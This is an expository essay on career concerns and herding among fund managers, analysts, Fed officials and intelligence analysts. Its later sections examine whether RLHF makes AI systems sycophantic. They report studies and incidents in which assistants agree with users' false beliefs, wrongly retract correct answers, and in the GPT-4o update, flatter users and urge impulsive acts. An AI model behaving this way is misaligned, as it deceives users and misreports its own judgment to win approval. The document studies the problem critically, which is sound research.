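Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who each ran a mutual fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as having lost her job if she left the fund and either disappeared from the industry's records or reappeared managing less money. By this measure, about 15 per cent of managers lost their jobs each year.

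Poor results raise a young fund manager's chance of losing the job more than an older manager's. Chevalier and Ellison adjusted each fund's return for how strongly it moved with the market. When the adjusted return was ten percentage points below average, the chance of losing the job rose by about 7 percentage points for a 44-year-old, the average age, and by about 14 for a 34-year-old. Career-concerns theory predicts this, because employers know less about a young manager and so learn more from one bad year.

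Among managers under 45, trailing the market hurt job security much more than beating it helped. Each point by which the fund trailed the market raised the chance of losing the job by about 1.7 points, while each point by which it beat the market lowered the chance by only about 0.3. Suppose a young manager whose fund matches the market takes a gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose five points. Her chance of losing the job rises by 8.6 points if the gamble fails and falls by 1.6 if it succeeds. On average, the gamble raises her chance of losing the job by 3.5 points, even though it costs her investors nothing on average. For older managers, the effects of trailing and beating the market did not differ significantly.

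Employers also seemed to care how a manager got her results. Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each fund's industry mix and risk level strayed from those of similar funds. The table shows, for managers with the same returns, the percentage-point change in the chance of losing the job when a manager's choices were unusual by one standard deviation.

| Manager | Unusual mix of industries | Unusual level of risk |
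|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Only three of these figures are statistically distinguishable from zero: the two for 35-year-olds who trailed the market, and the 2.7 for 45-year-olds with an unusual mix of industries. So the clearest result is that failing unconventionally is worse than failing conventionally, as Keynes said. The evidence that young managers suffer for succeeding unconventionally is weaker.

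The case of Jeff Vinik, who ran the Magellan fund at the investment company Fidelity, shows the same attitude, though he was already a star. He put a lot of the fund into technology shares in 1995 and beat 80 per cent of growth funds that year, but the press criticised him for the bet. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six points, and left. According to the New York Times, the trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it".

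Young managers behaved as if they understood the danger. Managers ten years younger than average were about 11 per cent closer to the typical mix of industries and 12 per cent closer to the typical level of risk. These differences are modest, and age and the other factors in the calculation accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between funds. The differences are also evidence against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that young managers exaggerate what they know. Chevalier and Ellison suggest the prediction may not fit the industry, because young managers probably don't know how good they are and find out along with their employers.

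Something other than reputation may explain the pattern. Older managers may have become harder to remove. Companies may dismiss managers to please investors, since the results suggest that replacing a manager after a bad year can cut the resulting outflow of investors' money by about half. A company that sells a fund as "growth" has promised its customers a style of investing, so it may punish a manager for departing from that style rather than for seeming incompetent. Whatever the company's reason, a young manager who wants to keep her job has the same incentive to conform.

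It is harder to show that managers who conformed were ignoring good evidence. An inexperienced young manager may have fewer ideas worth betting on, in which case she would be right to hold what others hold. Firing alone is unlikely to explain why the older managers in these data were bolder, because dismissing bold young managers should leave more cautious survivors.

Later research on the same industry supports the idea that a manager's record matters most. *Performance Isn't Everything* (Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche, 2014) finds that past returns and flows of investors' money largely determine managers' careers. But women were less likely to be promoted and kept their jobs for less time than men with otherwise similar records, so employers did not judge ability on results alone.

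### Stock analysts and economic forecasters

Analysts' forecasts are closer to advice than a fund's holdings are. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. As Chevalier and Ellison describe the results, younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus and tended to publish after their older colleagues.

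Job loss among analysts is hard to measure. Researchers usually infer it when an analyst disappears from a database of published forecasts, but some of those analysts have left for good jobs at investment firms. If bold analysts left for better jobs more often than others did, researchers would overestimate the penalty for boldness.

Owen Lamont found a similar age pattern among economists who forecast the whole economy. Chevalier and Ellison report that in an early version of his study, which covered 1971 to 1989, forecasters strayed further from the consensus as they got older. In the version published in 2002, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont added that the more radical forecasts were generally less accurate, so forecasters got worse as they became established. This is evidence against the idea that older economists departed from the consensus only because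 they knew more, since that should have made their unusual forecasts more accurate.

But Lamont's result does not show that the younger economists shaded their forecasts. If the radical forecasts were too extreme, the older economists may have been exaggerating while the younger ones reported what they believed.

Stock analysts differ from economists on this point. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, worked for a large brokerage or had more experience, and less likely if they covered many industries. The bold forecasts were more accurate than the herding ones. Clement and Tse conclude that bold forecasts include more of an analyst's private information, which makes them more useful to investors. Herding analysts may be holding evidence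 back, but they may also have less of it.

John Graham's *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999) compared newsletters' recommendations with those of Value Line, a widely read investment research service. It found that a newsletter was more likely to copy Value Line if its reputation was high, its ability was low, or the newsletters' private information was strongly correlated. The findings on ability and correlation match the models in which experts follow others. The reputation finding is the opposite of the pattern among fund managers, where the least established managers conformed most.

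Two differences may explain this. A young fund manager's employer can dismiss her after one bad year, whereas a newsletter depends on its subscribers, and a respected one has more of them to lose. Age is also only a rough measure of reputation, because some young managers are highly regarded and some older ones are not. Models of reputation differ on whether a good name makes experts bolder, and the field evidence has not settled the question.

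### Forecasts that overshoot

The direction of an analyst's mistakes can help show whether she shaded her forecasts, but a forecast's distance from the consensus can't. In the earlier example, clients expect profits to grow by 4 per cent and the analyst's honest estimate is 7. If she forecasts 7, the result should fall above and below her forecast about equally often. If she shades towards her clients and forecasts 5.5, the result will usually be higher. If she exaggerates and forecasts 8.5, it will usually be lower.

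*Who Herds?* (2006), by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, tests for shading in a way that allows for shared information and shared shocks. Suppose a recession causes 65 per cent of the forecasts above the consensus to turn out too high, but only 35 per cent of those below it to turn out too low. The average is still 50 per cent, as it should be if analysts are honest. If analysts shaded towards the consensus, both figures would fall and the average would be below 50 per cent. If they exaggerated their differences from it, the average would be above 50 per cent. The test also allows for general optimism, which likewise raises one figure and lowers the other.

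They found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts tended to go too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, used two other methods and similarly found that analysts, on average, gave their private information more weight than was best for accuracy.

This is compatible with the studies of young analysts, though it seems to contradict them. Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while the tests of direction compare forecasts with what happened. Suppose a junior and a senior analyst both have evidence that justifies a forecast of 7 when the consensus is 4. If the junior forecasts 7.5 and the senior 9, both are exaggerating, although the junior is closer to the consensus. The fear of dismissal would then make the junior's forecast more honest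 by offsetting some of her wish to stand out.

Exaggerated forecasts can also be more accurate than cautious ones. If profits grow by 7 per cent, an analyst who said 8 is off by one point, while one who stayed close to the consensus and said 4.5 is off by 2.5. So although Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, the bold ones may still have been exaggerated.

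The pressures on an analyst may also change over time. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat analysts as competitors in two contests, one for a place on an "All-star" list and one for rewards within their own firm. Using data from 1991 to 2007, they found that analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than those ahead to become bolder. The effect was stronger near the end of a contest and among inexperienced analysts. A junior analyst in no immediate trouble may stay close to the consensus, but once she has fallen behind, a bold forecast may be her best chance of catching up.

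This doesn't prove that analysts make these errors because they want to look able, since overconfidence would also lead them to give their own evidence too much weight. But Chen and Jiang found that analysts did this more when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus, and simple overconfidence should affect good and bad news equally.

Conflicts of interest are a likely reason for the difference. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages, but that optimistic analysts also fared better in their careers than equally accurate colleagues. When an analyst's firm had helped the company she covered sell its shares, accuracy mattered less to her career and optimism mattered more. The same shift occurred during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

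Analysts may also want to please the companies they cover. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied the years before Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of 2000 that stopped companies from giving favoured analysts important information first. Some analysts began with an optimistic forecast and cut it to a pessimistic one before the results came out, which let the company beat the forecast. These analysts were more accurate and less likely to lose their jobs than others. Companies may have rewarded them with information, which would explain their accuracy. If so, clients who judged these analysts by their accuracy would have overestimated their ability, because some of that accuracy came from pleasing managers.

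### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Officials rarely leave a record of what they say in private, but the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the main US interest rate for the Federal Reserve, did so almost by accident. Staff had taped its meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes, according to LSE's *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed though sterile*. Most members did not realise until late 1993 that the Fed was keeping transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed then agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

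Researchers can therefore read discussions from before the change, when members thought no outsider would ever see their exact words, and from after it, when they knew the public would. Economists treat the change as a natural experiment, an event that alters people's circumstances much as an experimenter might, because it came from a political dispute and not from anything in the economy.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, opposed publication, telling Congress he feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". His argument resembles the theory of reputation, with the public as the evaluator.

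Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied how publishing transcripts affected debate on the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. They used a model of members with career concerns and a new set of data on what members said in meetings. Because members often object in discussion and then vote with the majority, they looked for spoken disagreement with the chair's interest rate proposal as well as formal votes against it. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, when the committee agreed to publish its transcripts.

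This fits Greenspan's warning, but other things changed in the 1990s too. The economy grew steadily for most of the decade, which gave members less to argue about, and Greenspan's prestige rose. Members could also have moved their arguments into private conversations before the meeting, so fewer arguments in the transcripts would not prove that they had stopped disagreeing.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with some of these problems by comparing members with each other. Career-concerns theory implies that new members, like young fund managers, should respond more strongly to publicity than veterans, whereas a calmer economy should affect everyone. If, for example, veterans raised 10 per cent fewer objections after the change and newcomers raised 25 per cent fewer, this method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute the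 extra 15 percentage points to publicity.

To measure thousands of pages of talk, they used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as words about jobs or inflation, and treats each group as a topic. They could then calculate how many topics each member raised and how closely each member's choice of topics followed other people's.

Hansen and colleagues tested whether publicity made members prepare more thoroughly, which the researchers call discipline, or avoid saying anything unusual, which they call conformity. They found both effects. When the committee reviewed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to the veterans, but they took less part when it debated what to do about interest rates.

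To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how far other members later took up the topics that someone had raised. Newer members gained influence after the change, which suggests that better preparation outweighed conformity. But the measure is indirect, because a member can influence the topics that colleagues discuss without improving their decision, and a well-prepared speech can still leave out the speaker's doubts. The comparison also misses any effect that publicity had equally on newcomers and veterans, such as making everyone more guarded.

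The two studies of the Fed are consistent, because Meade and Stasavage counted disagreement, while Hansen and colleagues also measured the information that members contributed. A committee can learn more about the economy from its members while hearing fewer objections to the chair's plan. The psychologists' experiments on accountability had similarly mixed results.

*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same historical transcripts, suggests that FOMC members often disagreed more than their votes showed. According to a University of Texas summary, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), disagreement was pervasive, but the committee usually presented a united front, and its decisions followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's. Members who seemed to differ in how much inflation they would tolerate often differed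 in how many jobs they believed would be lost in bringing inflation down.

That last finding matters because members who disagree over beliefs could learn from each other's evidence. An outsider could not tell from a unanimous vote alone that some members expected the policy to cause much larger job losses than others did. But the united front is not evidence that members care about looking competent, since they may think the public will trust a central bank more if it speaks with one voice, or they may save open dissent for questions on which they have a chance of winning.

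### Intelligence on Iraqi weapons

American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war is a well-known case of experts agreeing and being wrong. In 2002, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, investigated the failure and reported in March 2005.

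The commission concluded that the agencies had been wrong in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments, and every analyst it questioned denied changing a conclusion because of pressure. But it also said that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism about the conventional wisdom. It was not authorised to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence, including whether they had misrepresented it to the public.

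The commission attributed the failure mainly to the analysts' own assumptions. Iraq had concealed weapons programmes in the past, and the agencies had underestimated its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002, analysts were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no weapons. When they found none, they tended to conclude that Iraq was hiding them well.

A strong prior belief could have produced the same mistake without any concern for reputation. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons, then sees evidence that is three times as likely to appear if Iraq has none. By Bayes' rule, she should still be 75 per cent sure. Twenty analysts who share her assumption and look at the same few sources can all honestly report that Iraq probably has weapons. Here the strong belief was the analysts' own, whereas in the retail example it was their audience's.

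The commission's finding on pressure does not rule out the reputational explanation either. An analyst who expects colleagues to think her naive if she doubts them can give her doubts too little weight without any instruction from a politician, and she may not notice that she is doing it. The analysts' denials are weak evidence, because admitting that they had bent a judgment would have damaged the reputations that this explanation assumes they care about.

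Some experts did dissent before the war. In the agencies' main joint assessment, in October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and specialists at the Department of Energy doubted that Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The dissenters worked for their own departments, and the Energy specialists had technical knowledge that other agencies lacked. Both circumstances make dissent easier in the models, but we can't tell from two examples which of them mattered.

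CIA analysts lost their jobs after the war for urging the agency to admit its mistake over Curveball, so their treatment can't have caused the errors of 2002. It is relevant to those errors only if analysts already expected such treatment. To find out, an investigator would need to know what each analyst privately believed before learning what colleagues and superiors thought, but the commission had to rely largely on finished reports and people's memories.

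## Does training on human approval give an AI system the same incentive?

The Iraq commission had to guess what analysts stood to gain or lose by dissenting. The incentive is easier to inspect with a language model, because a reward model scores every response and researchers can compare the scores of answers that agree and disagree with the user.

Training on human approval may give an AI system the same incentive that reputation gives human experts. The people who judge its responses often don't know the truth, and a response that confirms their opinion looks better to them. Training would then make such responses more common, so the system would end up agreeing with people more often than the facts warrant.

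### Judging without an answer key

The retail analyst's clients can eventually compare her forecast with the chain's profits. A rater who prefers one answer about a medical symptom to another usually has no later result to compare her choice with, and it goes into the preference data whether or not it was right. In some training, a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program or verifying a mathematical proof. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that if a reward of this kind still favoured wrong answers, the fault would lie in how the check was specified.

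When raters have no answer key, training on human approval most closely resembles the human models in which the truth stays hidden, and it combines two of them. The rater is like the newspaper readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, who want accurate news and therefore doubt a paper that contradicts what they believe. The AI's response is like the report of the worker in Prendergast's model, who is paid according to how close the report comes to the manager's own estimate.

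Suppose a rater is 75 per cent sure of something and sees two equally well-written answers, one confirming her view and one contradicting it. If she wants to pick the true answer, she should choose the one that agrees with her. Over 100 questions like this, she will be right about 75 times, and her other choices will train the reward model to prefer a wrong answer.

People seem to think better of an AI system that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated the model as more competent and more trustworthy when it shared their opinion. The correlations with competence were about 0.2, so agreement accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation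 in those ratings.

Participants also rated the agreeing model as warmer, which they would have had no reason to do if they cared only about accuracy. Most of the topics involved values as much as facts, so participants may have preferred that model more because they liked it than because they judged it more capable. They also rated it as more persuasive, although they changed their minds more after talking to a model that disagreed. Training on these ratings would therefore have favored the conversations that changed people's minds least.

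### Nobody has to want a reputation

The analyst who hides the late payments knows what she found and what her clients will think, but RLHF doesn't require the system to know or want anything of the kind. A newspaper that printed headlines at random and kept using whichever sort its readers rated highly would drift towards confirming their views, even if nobody there had thought about its reputation. The term sycophancy comes from research on strategic flattery among people, but *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that sycophancy in AI works in a fundamentally different way.

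The reputational models can still help predict which answers training will favour, but they can't establish that a system is concealing what it knows. A system that gives a sycophantic answer might have answered correctly if the user hadn't stated an opinion, or it might never have had a reliable answer.

The evaluator also differs. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers learn to discount stories that confirm their views, which keeps ordinary newspapers from misreporting every contrary finding. In the usual formulation of RLHF, the language model trains against a fixed reward model, which doesn't learn to discount agreement on its own. The penalty for drifting too far from the original language model limits the damage, and developers can collect new preference data.

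Raters also reward a response by choosing it over another. The judge in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* removed the pull towards her prior by favouring the more extreme claim. A rater has no reason to do this unless she is told to, and if she breaks ties by picking the answer nearer her own view, she strengthens the pull.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training against a fixed reward makes a model more sycophantic, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In one of their test questions, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks it can, though it can't.

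Suppose the model has four possible answers, with the invented rewards shown in this table. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favours high rewards. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

| Answer | Reward | Share before training | Share at *β* = 1 | Share at *β* = 2 |
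|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat correction | 0 | 50% | 24% | 6% |
| Correction with an explanation | 1 | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Hesitant agreement | 0.5 | 20% | 16% | 7% |
| Warm, confident agreement | 2 | 10% | 35% | 68% |
| Both agreeing answers together | | 30% | 51% | 75% |

The model agreed with the false belief 30 per cent of the time before training and 75 per cent after the stronger version, although raters liked an explained correction better than a hesitant agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases exactly when the average of *e*^(*βr*) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. At *β* = 1 the averages are 3.56 and 1.49. If *p* is the share of agreeing answers before training, the increase is

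*p*(1 − *p*) × (3.56 − 1.49) ÷ 2.11,

where 2.11 is the average over all four answers. With *p* at 0.3, this gives 21 percentage points.

Because of the term *p*(1 − *p*), training adds little agreement with the error if the original model almost never agrees with it. With the same two averages, a model that agreed 1 per cent of the time before training would agree only 2.4 per cent of the time afterwards.

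Light training increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The effect of stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the explained correction earned 2.5 instead of 1. Agreeing answers would still have the higher average reward, 1.0 against 0.71, so very light training would still increase agreement slightly. But at *β* = 2, agreement would fall to 17 per cent because the explained correction would displace most other answers. Conversely, strong training can increase agreement when a reward model favours corrections on average but gives its highest scores to a few flattering answers.

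A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and showing the user the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues find that this has a similar effect. With the rewards in the table, the user would get an agreeing answer 52 per cent of the time if the developer generated four answers, and 82 per cent with sixteen.

### What raters have to prefer

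The reward model learns its scores from raters' choices, so any bias towards agreement must come from those choices or from errors in fitting the model to them. Given the scores in the table, raters would prefer the warm agreement to the explained correction 73 per cent of the time, and the hesitant agreement to the explained correction 38 per cent of the time.

To summarise such choices, Shapira and colleagues pair every agreeing answer with every correcting one, take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average the results, giving more weight to answers the model produces more often. In the example the average is 0.71, which equals the gap between the two groups' average rewards. If the reward model can fit raters' choices exactly, light training increases agreement when this number is positive and reduces it when negative. If the fit is imperfect, the conclusion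 still holds when the bias is large enough compared with the error.

A simple count of raters' choices can be misleading. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are so absurd that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are slightly negative because the absurd answers lose so heavily. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement, but anything stronger would increase it, since the absurd answers would soon disappear and leave the ones that usually win.

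Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them. They took factual questions to which a user had added a misleading hint or a challenge, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with three open reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, and on the others it made sycophancy less common.

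So these reward models favoured the correction more often than not. The 30 to 40 per cent figure may also overstate how often they rewarded error. To get agreeing answers, the researchers told the model never to admit that the user might be wrong, and raters may simply like the resulting confident style, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. At least one question, about the model's favourite colour, had no false belief to correct. The three reward models were small, and commercial developers often use larger ones and private data.

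### When the rater is not the user

Prendergast's manager judges advice that she asked for herself, but a paid rater often judges a reply to someone else. Suppose 30 per cent of people believe that muscle can turn into fat, and raters choose whichever answer they believe. A user tells an AI system that he thinks it can. If developers pick raters at random, 70 per cent of them will prefer a reply that corrects him, even though he wanted agreement. But if users rate their own conversations, the replies to this claim will be rated by people who believe it, and nearly all of them will prefer a reply that agrees.

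For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a system will become more sycophantic when the person who writes the question also rates the answers. Independent raters wouldn't remove the bias entirely, because a rater who knows the truth may still choose the more supportive reply on the user's behalf, and raters share many of the public's misconceptions. Still, the conjecture fits the advice that Prendergast's manager should hide her opinion until the worker has finished. A user who states his view in the question reveals it before the system answers, and if he also rates the answers, the reward model can learn to detect that view in the question.

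### A wrong model of the rater

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead explains sycophancy as a sensible response to a mistaken idea of what raters want. In the paper's model, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects him, then learns whether he approved. The agent assumes that agreement and honesty are opposites, so if agreeing wins approval 60 per cent of the time, correcting must win it 40 per cent of the time. In reality, each rate can take any value.

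Suppose users approve 80 per cent of corrections and 60 per cent of agreements, but the agent assumes the two rates add up to 100 per cent. If it always agrees, it sees 60 per cent approval, concludes that corrections would get only 40, and keeps agreeing. Even if it corrected one user in ten, its best single estimate of the approval rate for agreement would be 56 per cent, so it would still prefer to agree. An agent that started out honest would stay honest. If users approved only 40 per cent of corrections and 30 per cent of agreements, the agent would switch back and forth, because whichever it tried would make the other look better.

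An agent with a correct model would be honest whenever corrections earned more approval than agreement. Xu and colleagues' agent is certain to settle on honesty only if corrections win approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. If agreement wins approval at least half the time, the agent may not settle on honesty, even when corrections win approval more often.

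They tested this on six families of language models, with 100 combinations of the two approval rates. Each model made 50 choices in a row while seeing its ten most recent choices and their results. The models were reliably honest only at the approval rates where the theory predicts honesty. When users approved of both options, behaviour varied widely between runs. When users disapproved of both, the models switched most often.

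This experiment trained no models, so it shows how models respond to a record of feedback, not what RLHF does to them. The persistence and switching would also result from a much simpler habit of repeating whatever just won approval and changing after disapproval. The trap also requires people to rate answers one at a time, as they do with a thumbs-up button. If a rater instead always chooses between an answer that agrees and one that corrects, a win for one is a loss for the other, so the agent's assumption is true and the trap disappears.

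### Misleading the audience

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, rational clients are not misled on average because they know how much an analyst's forecasts are worth. Users of an AI system may not know how much its answers are worth.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who starts out undecided about a claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user gives an opinion, and the chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60 per cent of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just gave, inventing evidence if necessary.

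The users apply Bayes' rule perfectly but think the chatbot is impartial. If it is sycophantic in every reply, half of them become at least 99 per cent sure of something false. If it is sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies, false certainty is still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention.

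Chandra and colleagues report that users who know the chatbot may be sycophantic remain vulnerable, though less so. This is compatible with the economists' result. If a user's beliefs about the chatbot are right on average, she will be wrong about one time in a hundred when she is 99 per cent sure of something. Half of all users can end up deluded only if they misjudge the chatbot.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating sycophancy as a biased choice of examples. A user who sees only examples that fit her theory becomes very sure of it on little evidence. In the paper's experiment, people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became slightly more confident over three rounds, by 5.4 points on average.

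Real users vary in how much they discount agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some who noticed sycophancy, stopped conversing with the system and used it only for practical tasks. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophancy raised people's trust in the AI. Sceptics who stop conversing also stop rating conversations, so developers who learn from users' ratings get a larger share of them from people who like the agreement.

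### Does trust make disagreement cheaper?

The human theory predicts that disagreeing does less harm to an adviser's reputation when people trust her ability. Suppose a user is 75 per cent sure of something, and an AI system contradicts him. If he thinks the system is right 60 per cent of the time, he should put the chance that it is right this time at 33 per cent, and he will probably mark the answer down. If he thinks it is right 95 per cent of the time, he should put the chance at 86 per cent and approve. His judgment changes at the point where his trust in the system equals his confidence in himself, as in the retail example. People who trust a system should therefore rate its corrections less harshly.

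This works only when people rate one answer at a time. A rater who compares two answers from the same system gains nothing from knowing that it is usually right, because its record supports both answers equally. She has only her own 75 per cent and whatever she can learn from the answers themselves. A system's good reputation would therefore not protect developers who rely on such comparisons, except where its answers contain better arguments.

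Some evidence supports the first step, that people defer more to a system they think is competent. In an experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that participants departed further from the AI's judgments if they thought the average person was better at the task than the AI, though the correlation was only 0.18. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that people who considered themselves experts became less willing to accept advice from an AI that always offered it. The number of times the AI had disagreed with them did not explain the decline, so disagreement may not be the reason an adviser's reputation falls with such people.

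Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, come closer to testing the systems themselves. They gave nine language models a short description of the user's background and personality. With this description, the models more often challenged the assumptions in users' questions when giving personal advice. When they debated users as equals, the description made them more open to the user's position. In longer debates with one of the models, rebuttals based on the user's own experience made it abandon its position more often.

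An adviser whose standing lets it disagree more freely would behave like this, but Kelley and Riedl changed the setting and the information about the user, and did not vary how capable people thought the model was. They suggest that the models reproduce how differently advisers and friends talk in their training data. A direct test would collect ratings from groups of people who had been told different things about a system's accuracy, train a copy of the system on each group's ratings, and compare how often the copies corrected users' mistakes. No published study appears to have done this.

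## Where does excessive agreement in AI systems come from?

Early tests for sycophancy mostly had a user state an opinion and then ask the model a question about it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used more ordinary requests in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The researchers, who worked at or with the AI developer Anthropic, tested five assistants: two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Meta.

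In the first test, the assistant commented on an argument, a poem or a maths solution. Its comments were more favourable when the user said he liked the text or had written it, and less favourable when he said he disliked it. In the second, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied that he didn't think that was right. Claude 1.3, one of the Anthropic models, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even when they had given the first answer a high confidence rating.

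In the third test, the user suggested a wrong answer but said he was really not sure of it. This reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, and GPT-4 was the least affected. In the fourth, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the wrong poet's name in their analysis, and one discussed John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

The researchers had checked that each assistant could name the right poet when asked directly, so these mistakes did not come from ignorance. Ignorance is often hard to rule out when a model agrees with something false.

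Some deference to users is reasonable, because a user who objects may know something the assistant doesn't. Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and users object to 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. An answer that a user objects to then has about a 31 per cent chance of being wrong, so the assistant should recheck it but usually keep it.

### What raters chose

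Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. Using these comparisons, a statistical model correctly predicted which response people had chosen 71 per cent of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

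Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice. They were also more likely to choose a truthful response. The effects were modest, as no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers also examined the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote or collected 266 common misconceptions and compared responses that agreed with each one to responses that corrected it. The reward model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained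 correction, though less reliably on hard misconceptions. The agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were probably more persuasive than what users normally see.

Optimizing answers for this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often as Anthropic trained it by reinforcement learning.

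The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training on ordinary text and example responses must have contributed too. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained. Training for approval may therefore sustain sycophancy that the model learned earlier.

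### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

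OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a longer account. The update had added a reward signal to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It had also changed the model's memory of users and its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

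Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Because users' approval had also helped to train the model, the trial was likely to miss any fault that approval had introduced.

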